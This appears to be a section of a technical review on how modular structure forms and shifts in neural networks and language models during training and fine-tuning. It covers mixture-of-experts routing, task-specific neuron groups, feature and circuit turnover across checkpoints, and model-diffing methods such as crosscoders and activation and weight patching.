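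A second comparison shows that groups can specialize and still depend on one another. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same extra loss but left all the groups on. Its groups also came to prefer different classes, but performance suffered when only the winning group stayed on at test time, because no group had been trained to work without the others. Networks trained with one active group lost accuracy when all the groups were turned on, falling from 58.1% to 53.5% with one layer of groups and from 59.4% to 36.2% with two. They still did better with all the groups on than the control did with only one on.

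### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already contain something like competing groups. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the MLP in a transformer layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router gives expert $i$ the probability $p_i$, the output is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output and the sum covers the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls routing hard when each module is either on or off and soft when all of them are active to some degree. Choosing the top $k$ is hard routing, and it saves computation because the other experts don't run. As in Rossigneux and Haroun's method, an extra loss term keeps the router from sending everything to a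 few favourites.

Having separate experts doesn't make a standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model modular in any useful sense. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that the experts in such a model specialise in things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Any text contains all of these, so a task in a single field still uses most of the experts. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a field lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping only an eighth lowered it by about 15.

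### Experts that share a document

Wang and colleagues trained a model called EMO to group its experts by subject, without giving it subject labels. Because the tokens of one document are usually about the same thing, the router selects one pool of experts for each document, made up of those with the highest average probabilities over all its tokens. It then chooses each token's experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model doesn't become dependent on one size.

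The rule conflicts with the usual way of balancing the load. If the balancing term covers only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens to spread over many experts, which the pool prevents. Training became stable when Wang and colleagues balanced the load over a much larger set of documents, so that different documents could use different experts.

The model has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token, including one that it uses for every token. About 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time, and it was trained on 1 trillion tokens. With all its experts, it scored slightly below a standard MoE model on four of five sets of tests and slightly above it on the fifth, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Its score fell by about 1 point with only a quarter of the experts, and by about 3 with an eighth. A few example questions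 were enough to choose which experts to keep for a field. The experts also divided by subject, with groups for health, politics, and film and music reviews, though less so in the early layers.

On questions from no particular field, small selections of experts did worse than small models trained from scratch, as one would expect if each group holds the knowledge of its own subject.

Wang and colleagues also took a standard MoE model already trained on 1 trillion tokens and applied the document rule only during a final 50 billion tokens, less than 5% of its training. EMO went through the same final stage but had followed the rule from the start.

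| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU accuracy, rule from the start | MMLU accuracy, rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and roughly 10 for a standard model, so the short final stage brought most of the benefit. The order was less consistent on a set of school mathematics problems, where the late version did slightly better with all the experts in place. The experts' roles could evidently still change after a trillion tokens of ordinary training, which suggests that later training can reorganise a large model's modules as well as create them.

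### Why plain training seldom finds modules

Qian and colleagues observe that gradient descent tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. As in simulated evolution, mixed solutions are far more numerous. The comparisons in these experiments are consistent with this. Networks with constant noise, networks whose activations could be negative, ordinary image classifiers and standard MoE models all learned their tasks but remained more mixed than the versions trained under pressure toward modularity.

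The successful methods all discourage interference between tasks. When noise grows with activity, a mixed unit adds more error, and an energy penalty discourages the larger constant that the unit needs. Rossigneux and Haroun's groups can't rely on the rest of their layer, and in EMO a document's tokens can't use experts outside the document's pool. An explicit penalty on connections, like the one Soligo and colleagues used to separate the directions of movement, acts directly on the links through which tasks interfere.

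Training without any added pressure can still separate tasks sometimes. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned to add two pairs of numbers in two almost separate sets of weights. An added pressure also doesn't always favour separation. When the corners of the data are missing, the same energy penalty makes mixed units the better solution.

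## When structure forms in language models, and how it moves as training continues

Language models train without most of the pressures that separated tasks in smaller networks. The loss doesn't penalise connections or active neurons, and weight decay doesn't favour modules. Yet trained models contain groups of neurons that serve different kinds of task. Some of this grouping appears very early in training, but the individual neurons, features and attention heads behind it keep changing long afterwards.

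### Modules in finished models

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for such groups in two early language models, T5 and the Switch Transformer. The Switch Transformer's neurons already come in groups because it is a mixture-of-experts model. For T5, which has no built-in groups, the researchers sorted the neurons in each layer into 16 groups by how their activity was related, without changing the model's computation. They then scored how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 kinds of yes-or-no question, such as which of two senses a word has or whether a stated fact is true.

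Neurons that were good at the same type of question tended to be in the same groups. Disturbing the 3% of groups most relevant to a type of question lowered performance on those questions to close to chance. This lowered performance more than disturbing the same number of neurons chosen individually by their scores.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that much larger models are modular in a similar way. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because the human brain has a separate network for each.

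To find the neurons behind each task, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). Activation patching would have to rerun the model separately for each of more than a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all of their effects together:

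$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are neuron $i$'s activations on the original and alternative prompts, and $M$ measures how strongly the model favours the original prompt's answer over the alternative's.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and $M$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation. The neuron's score is $1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. A neuron whose activation differs by 3.0 but hardly affects the answer (a derivative of 0.01) scores only 0.03. The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly between the two activations, so it can be wrong for a neuron whose effect levels off.

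For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

They then tested the neurons' effects directly. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

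| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The models made grammatical errors after losing language neurons but could largely still reason. When they lost neurons for physical reasoning instead, they wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

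These modules are quite loose. For sets of equal size, a Jaccard overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of a task's top neurons are not common to its domain. An overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6%. Even the 3.0% overlap is far above the 0.05% expected for two random sets of this size. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari et al., 2025) likewise reports that language models form distinct clusters of modules but lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological brains.

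Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other on the surface, which might explain why their neurons overlap. Seven of Han and colleagues' nine physical tasks, for example, use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. If shared wording explained the overlap, a weaker model should show it too, so they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a small 2019 model that could not solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 differs from the six models in many other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that wording alone doesn't produce the finer divisions.

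### The first steps of training

Zhang and colleagues also found that, in their models, the functions of whole groups of neurons were largely stable after about 15% of training, while those of individual neurons took until about 75%. They conclude that a coarse modular structure forms first and the details settle later. Part of the difference may be statistical, however, because a group's score is the average of its neurons' scores, and an average fluctuates less than the individual scores.

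A much closer look at early training comes from Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*. They trained Pythia-410M from scratch twice and applied attribution patching after every step. They used 14 tasks like those of Han and colleagues: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning. For each task they took the top 1% of neurons, which is 983, and counted what share of them two tasks had in common. (This share is higher than the Jaccard overlap. A share of 14%, for example, is a Jaccard overlap of 7.5%.)

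Before any training, two of the tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with 1% for random sets. In both tasks, the model must choose a noun that agrees with a word such as "that" or "those". One task uses regular nouns (boy, boys) and the other irregular ones (axis, axes). A third version, which puts an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish", shared less than 3% with either of the others.

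A network with random weights can't have a module for grammatical agreement, so the overlap must come from something else, likely the wording of the prompts. In the two plain versions, the original and alternative prompts end in different words, "that" and "those". Attribution patching uses the activations at the last position, so the same swap of words affects many of the same neurons in both tasks. In the third version, the last word is the adjective, which is the same in both prompts. The MLP in the first layer of a Pythia model receives only the current token, so its activations are identical for both prompts and every score there must be zero.

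Li and Li found scores of exactly zero in the first layer for the adjective task, while the other two tasks had roughly 40% of their top neurons there. But they do not establish the cause. When they replaced the adjective with a random word, the first-layer scores did not disappear. Wording can explain this only if the inserted word differed between the two prompts.

In one run, the overlap between the two plain versions stayed between 13% and 16% for the first 17 training steps, then jumped 7 percentage points at step 19. After that it swung between 24% and 44% until step 80, when it jumped another 15 points and settled at 53–61%. The other run had similar jumps at steps 23–25 and 74–75.

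It isn't clear what triggered the jumps. The learning rate was rising throughout, but the jumps didn't grow in proportion to it, and Li and Li didn't test other schedules. Both runs received the same data in the same order, so an unusual batch could also have caused the second jump. A jump in overlap doesn't mean that any neuron changed suddenly. The measure has a sharp cut-off at rank 983, and many small changes can push neurons across it at about the same time. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many attention heads each improved gradually but the model's overall behaviour changed abruptly.

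Even after the jumps, the module kept only a small core of shared neurons, and the rest of its membership changed often. In the run with the larger second jump, 2,303 neurons belonged to the module at some point in the first 85 steps, and 1,124 of them joined or left at least three times. At step 80 the two tasks shared about 518 neurons, only 165 of which had also been shared at step 24.

No comparable structure lasted in the other domains. The physical tasks overlapped with one another almost exactly as much as with tasks from other domains, except that the overlap between two of them rose briefly around step 20. The model also barely improved on these tasks. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result for GPT-2. In both cases, a model that couldn't yet do the reasoning lacked modules for it.

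All of this comes from two runs of one small model, and the runs differed in numerical precision. The longest measurements stop at step 165, whereas the public Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps. The account of the jumps and the stable core is based on three versions of one grammar task. These results show that a shared set of neurons can form within the first 0.1% of training, but not that the major divisions in a large model form that early.

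### Interference or accident

Han and colleagues suggest that models separate domains because this avoids interference. Predicting the next word of a detective story can take grammar, logic and guesses about motives at once. If the same neurons represented all of these, the signals could get mixed up, and an adjustment that improved one skill during training could damage another. Separate neurons avoid both problems. Saving energy might also separate skills in a brain, but it can't be the reason in a language model.

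The rival explanation is that the divisions are an accident. On this view, the architecture and the first steps of training happen to favour certain neurons for certain inputs, and later training amplifies these early differences.

The link between modules and ability supports interference as the explanation for them, because skills can't interfere with each other until the model starts to learn them. The pattern of overlaps was also similar in all six of Han and colleagues' models, which come from four developers' families, and this counts against pure accident. In smaller networks, the methods that produced modules all discouraged interference between tasks. But Han and colleagues didn't vary the amount of interference, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

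Li and Li argue that interference can't be the origin of the divisions, because the overlap existed before any learning. If the wording of the prompts explains that overlap, the argument is weak. Their measurements of conflict are more relevant. In one run, the two tasks' gradients on their shared neurons began to conflict as the shared set grew, and aligned again after many neurons had dropped out. We would expect this if training removes neurons that cause interference. In the other run, the conflict was much smaller and no similar drop followed, yet the tasks came to share just as many neurons.

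A simpler explanation may be that two tasks that need the same computation tend to use the same neurons. Unrelated tasks would then overlap little even without pressure to keep them apart, since each uses only a thousandth of the network. On this view, the 12.9% overlap needs explaining more than the 3.0% does, and reuse explains it. To distinguish reuse from interference, an experimenter would have to change how often the tasks occur together in training and see whether their neurons move apart.

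Chance early in training affects which solution a network reaches. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers copy a checkpoint and continue training each copy with different random noise. Copies made early can end up in separate regions of low loss. Copies made later reach solutions connected by a straight line in weight space along which the loss never rises, so chance no longer affects the result much. The order of the data matters too. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bruijns and others in which a model that saw one task before another during pretraining developed separable circuits for the two.

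Li and Li found that the pattern of overlaps repeated across random seeds, but the timing of the jumps and the identity of the neurons varied. The most plausible way to combine the two explanations seems to be that what a model has to learn determines which tasks share neurons, while chance determines which neurons they share.

### Features that last through pretraining

Features can be followed through much more of training than the neurons in a newly formed module can. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They used a separate SAE for each checkpoint and each of four layers. A feature's position in one SAE is unrelated to its position in another, so they had to match features across checkpoints.

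Stecher and colleagues matched features across checkpoints by comparing when they are active. They ran every SAE on the same 20,000 token positions and computed the correlation between the activations of each feature at one checkpoint and each feature at the next. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the total correlation, and accepted a pair if its correlation was at least 0.5. They counted a feature with no earlier partner as born, and one with no later partner as dead.

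Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1% of training as afterwards. The researchers could track only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Most of these (37 and 29, respectively) were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model's predictions were still poor.

Features active in a wide range of contexts lasted much longer. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The long-lived features are still hard to pick out in advance. When the researchers selected the 37 most promising candidates at step 1,000, only four were long-lived. This was about nine times better than chance, but it missed nearly all the long-lived features.

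To measure how much the model depends on the long-lived features, Stecher and colleagues replaced all of them with their average values in every layer at once and recorded how much the prediction loss rose. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size: equally general features that had not lasted as long, and features that were active about as often but had no narrower features nested inside them.

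| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Equally general, shorter-lived | 0.57 nats | 0.14 nats |
| No nested features | −0.01 nats | 0.24 nats |

In the larger model, the long-lived features clearly mattered most. In the smaller one, the margins of error of the top two groups overlap.

The result is less impressive when the features are broken down by type. Of the 51 long-lived features in the smaller model, 32 had a recognisable meaning, such as words that open a paragraph or legal boilerplate. Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The other 19 responded mostly to text such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats. So the features that both last and matter seem mainly to handle text encoding, and are unlikely to be the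 ones a safety researcher would most want to track.

The tokens a feature responds to also settled earlier than its direction. At step 1,000, the long-lived features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were nearly unrelated to their final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 into the final SAEs, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when the features were removed altogether.

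The method exaggerates this contrast because it counts two features as the same only if they are active on similar tokens. This excludes features whose responses changed a lot, but not features whose directions changed a lot. The directions do drift, though, and this can make a probe or an SAE fail even when the feature it was meant to detect still exists. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate directions without changing what the features respond to, but they didn't test this.

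Other researchers avoid the matching problem by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary shared by several checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, studies that follow features through pretraining, with crosscoders and other methods, agree on a rough order. Features for particular tokens and surface patterns form first, and abstract features, including ones that work across languages, form later. Individual features start out noisy and become coherent. A feature's direction keeps drifting for a while after its meaning is established, then stabilises. The study that found this drift carried each SAE's weights over to the next checkpoint, so the result doesn't depend on Stecher and colleagues' way of matching features.

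### Circuits that keep their algorithm but change their parts

The same issue arises for circuits, at the level of attention heads. Most circuit studies look at one checkpoint of one model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a rerun with another random seed, or earlier in training.

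Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In another, it has to supply a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732.

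They scored connections by a method similar to attribution patching and kept just enough of the highest-scoring ones for the circuit to reach 80% of the full model's performance. The circuits could contain at most 5% of the model's connections.

Models of very different sizes learned each task after about the same amount of text, and the attention heads that perform it appeared at the same time or just before. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models. The heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn these tasks any faster, and their speed may be limited by the time these heads take to form.

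Some heads later performed their function more weakly or stopped performing it, yet performance on the task stayed the same. In the John and Mary task, other heads took over, and the overall algorithm still identified the name that occurs twice, suppressed it and copied the other one. In larger models, circuits tended to contain more components and their membership was more stable, but it could still shift considerably late in training.

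These findings are more encouraging for explaining how a model does a task than for listing the heads responsible. They come from tasks that even small models can learn, so more complex skills could be less stable. Each circuit may also fail to account for up to a fifth of the model's performance.

### When attention heads change jobs

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured how much the set of induction heads changes during training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters. Xu tested every attention head at eight to ten points in each model's training, using random sequences that contained a repeated pair. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times its attention to a typical other position.

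Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text is.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens until at least three induction heads exist | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion (earliest checkpoint) |
| Tokens until at least half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Jaccard overlap between the first and final sets of induction heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

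About two-thirds of the final induction heads already qualified as induction heads within the first 0.3–2% of training. A researcher could therefore find most of the final circuit very early, but couldn't tell which of the heads found then would remain in it. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE later lost the induction pattern almost completely, falling from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less. Another head rose from 25 to 165 times the baseline.

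The overlaps are based on very few heads, since the final circuits contain only three or four. OLMo's overlap was 0.33 even though it lost no heads, because it started with one head and gained two. Xu also had only one training run of each model. Some turnover is well supported, because it appeared in all three models and at several cut-offs, but the exact figures could easily differ in another run.

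Xu switched heads off to test whether a head that stops looking like an induction head still contributes to the task. In Pythia, three early induction heads later became attention sinks. Switching them off reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not reduce it at the end of training. One head in OLMoE also became a sink, and removing it made almost no difference.

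Another OLMoE head had switched to attending to earlier occurrences of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop, since accuracy on these random sequences was only about 4–5% by then. To continue a repeated sequence, a model first has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, so this head had moved to another step of the same circuit. A third head had performed that step throughout training and never qualified as an induction head, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Tests based on attention patterns can therefore miss part of a circuit and can also include heads that will soon leave it.

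Once a head became a sink, it stayed one at every later checkpoint in all three models. The heads that changed were those with specialised jobs. Barez and colleagues also report that induction heads turn into heads that carry a compact representation of the task shown by a prompt's examples. Researchers who label a head at one checkpoint therefore need to check the label at the next, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

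### Continued training on new facts

The evidence so far concerns a single run of pretraining. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) studied what happens when a pretrained model goes on to learn new facts from new text. It focused on knowledge circuits, which can by themselves reproduce the model's answers about a body of facts.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that these circuits develop in two phases. At first the model quickly builds a rough, inefficient circuit whose components and connections change a lot. After a turning point, the circuit's layout becomes largely stable, and further training mainly adjusts the weights within it. The middle and deeper layers learn to extract the new facts before the earlier layers enrich their representations of the subjects. The model learns facts about familiar subjects more efficiently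 than facts about entirely new ones.

During continued training, a circuit found soon after the new text begins may change its layout a little later, while one found after the turning point should last longer, provided the data stays the same.

A model that learns new facts could use its existing circuits without disturbing them, or the adjustments that improve its new circuits could damage the old ones. Wang and colleagues' document-pool experiment shows that even a short final stage of training can reorganise a model.

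## How two checkpoints are compared, and how much difference is chance

Fine-tuning shifts nearly all of a model's weights slightly, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones doesn't show whether a particular circuit or feature is still there. Model diffing methods compare the internals of two models in more informative ways. They have to account for the fact that two models can do the same thing with different parts, and that a method's results can vary between runs, even on an unchanged model.

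### Different parts, unsteady instruments

Units in a layer can swap places, and a computation can use different directions in activation space, without changing the network's output. So comparing two networks unit by unit is meaningless if they started from different random weights.

Checkpoints from one base model are easier to compare because they start with the same units. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning rotates the activations as a whole. For each of five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Zhou used half of the prompts to find the rotation that best aligned the two models, then applied it to the other half. Zhou's measure of how the models differed hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. One overall rotation therefore probably doesn't explain the differences, but single features can still drift, as they did in Stecher and colleagues'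 Pythia checkpoints.

Some apparent differences between checkpoints can come from the tools used to measure them. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, cite a finding that SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. A researcher who trained one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model could therefore conclude that most features had been replaced, even if the two models were identical. In activation patching, the choice of output measure and of how to corrupt the input can also change which components seem important, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

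The main methods have different requirements and provide different kinds of evidence. Correlational methods only observe the two models, while causal methods change something and measure the effect.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | An SAE trained on the base model, and both models' activations on the same texts | How active each of the base model's features is in each model | Correlational |
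| Crosscoder | Both models' activations on the same texts | One list of features, with a separate direction for each model | Correlational |
| Stitching | Early layers of one network, late layers of another, and a small trained layer between them | The accuracy lost by joining them | Causal, though the trained layer can hide differences |
| Exchange of activations | The same input, run through both models | The change in output when one model receives some of the other's activations | Causal |
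| Exchange of weights | The same input, and some of one model's weights copied into the other | The change in an output or internal state | Causal |

### Dictionaries for two models

With a fixed dictionary, feature 512 is the same direction in every checkpoint, so differences can't come from training a second SAE. But the dictionary has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created, and a low reconstruction error doesn't rule out such missing features. Chen and colleagues' dictionary captured about 94% of the variance in the activations of the base model and of two post-trained versions. Yet the change it captured at each token was only weakly aligned with the true change, with a cosine of 0.26 for one version and 0.32 for the other.

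A crosscoder learns its features from both models at once. For each token it computes one set of feature strengths $f_j$ and uses them to reconstruct both activation vectors:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature has a direction $d_j$ for each model, and $b$ is a constant. If a feature's direction shrinks to zero length in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature is called "chat-only", and fine-tuning apparently added it.

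Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such features are artefacts of the usual L1 penalty, which penalises each feature by $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$.

The first artefact, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model whenever it is active, and the penalty has weight 0.4. For a true strength $c$, the crosscoder's reconstructed strength $u$ minimises $(c-u)^2 + 0.4u$, which gives $u = c - 0.2$, or zero if $c$ is below 0.2. The feature's reconstructed strength is therefore 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so it looks new although the base model already had it.

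The second, latent decoupling, splits a shared feature in two. The penalty is the same for one feature with two directions as for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature active on the same tokens, so it doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect these artefacts, they measured how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in each model's activations:

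$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}, \qquad \beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Applying the same formula to the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

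The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but most failed this check. Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch. This rule doesn't push weak base directions to zero, and a split feature takes up two of the limited places in the batch instead of one. Most of the resulting chat-only features passed the check.

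They also tested the features causally by adding chat features to the base model's activations at a middle layer, running the result through the rest of the chat model, and comparing the predictions with the real chat model's. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer (excluding the very first) and 59% over whole answers. With BatchTopK, the most chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the early gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did.

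A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Crosscoders are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that patching takes many runs and requires researchers to choose beforehand which behaviour to test, while dictionaries can search for changes on a larger scale. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using crosscoders first, then validating the results with other methods.

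### Joining two networks

In model stitching, a researcher feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers through a small trainable layer, and trains only that layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the stitching penalty, which is the joined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers. The connecting layer must be very simple, so that it can translate between the two networks' activations but can't do much of the task itself.

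A low penalty shows that the late layers can use the early layers' output, but the two networks may still represent things differently. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image classifiers at mismatched depths, sending the output of a late layer in one to a much earlier layer in the other, and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer found activations that happened to work but differed from those the receiving layers normally get. Training the connecting layer also adds variation between runs, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

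### Exchanging activations

Activations can usually be moved between two checkpoints of one base model without a connecting layer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes the simplest exchange, activation patching. The researcher runs both models on the same text, replaces one layer's activations in the first model with the second model's, and measures how much this changes the first model's preference for a good answer over a bad one. Replacing the whole residual stream at every position is equivalent to running the second model's early layers followed by the first model's late ones, because the late layers receive nothing else from their own model.

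Zhou used this fact to test whether a change in the late layers works by itself or depends on changes in the early layers. Let $Y(U, L)$ be how strongly a combination of early layers $U$ and late layers $L$ favours the fine-tuned model's next token over the base model's. With B for base and D for fine-tuned,

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B), \qquad C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B.$$

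If $C$ is near zero, the fine-tuned late layers work about as well after the base model's early layers as after the fine-tuned ones. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers raised the score for the right token by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after the fine-tuned ones. In the five instruction-tuned models, the average effect was 0.76 after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after the fine-tuned ones, so about two-thirds of the 2.44 depended on changes to earlier layers.

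The dependence can differ even when two models learn the same answers. Zhou fine-tuned copies of two base models to give answers in four formats. Some copies learned to use each format in response to an ordinary request for it, and others in response to a meaningless code. $C$ was higher with the codes in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.6 for one base model and 4.2 for the other. A researcher who tested the late layers only inside the fine-tuned model would miss this difference.

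Exchanging smaller parts of two models can locate a change more precisely. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model within a plane of features thought to carry the improvement raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along a few of the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. In *Represented but misread*, the difference between two versions of OLMo 2 appeared from layer 12 onward at the positions after the text being judged, but at no layer within the text itself.

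A hybrid can also behave unlike either of the models it combines. In a second model in *Represented but misread*, copying fine-tuned activations into the base model at layer 12 lowered its score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. An exchange therefore gives stronger evidence if copying the fine-tuned activations into the base model produces the new behaviour and copying the base activations into the fine-tuned model removes it.

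### Exchanging weights

Exchanging activations shows where a change takes effect, which may not be where training made it, because a component's activations also depend on its inputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copy a component's weights instead. The effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from the fine-tuned model}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

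averaged over many inputs. In their experiments, $F$ measures how closely the model's state at a chosen layer matches a direction associated with following instructions. A component whose weights didn't change scores exactly zero, however different its activations are.

Sun and colleagues used this method to trace instruction following from components in shallow layers, through middle-layer attention heads that collect their signals, to later components that produce the response. Testing every neuron would take too long, so they estimated most effects from gradients, as attribution patching does for activations. Copying one component at a time can miss changes that only work together, such as when one component produces a new signal and another changes to use it.

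### Whether a circuit depends on the examples

Circuit discovery may give a different circuit after fine-tuning because of the method rather than a change in the model. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit even when the model stays the same. They run the discovery method on many random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability $p$. They include a component in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, exclude it if more than $\tau$ of the runs leave it out, and otherwise make no decision.

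This leads to a guarantee. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, a random subset contains none of them, and the change makes no difference. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the decision stays the same under any five changes to the examples. Researchers estimate the shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It does not cover changes to the model's weights, but it can still help when comparing checkpoints. If swapping five examples can remove a component from the circuit, the component's absence after fine-tuning is poor evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit.

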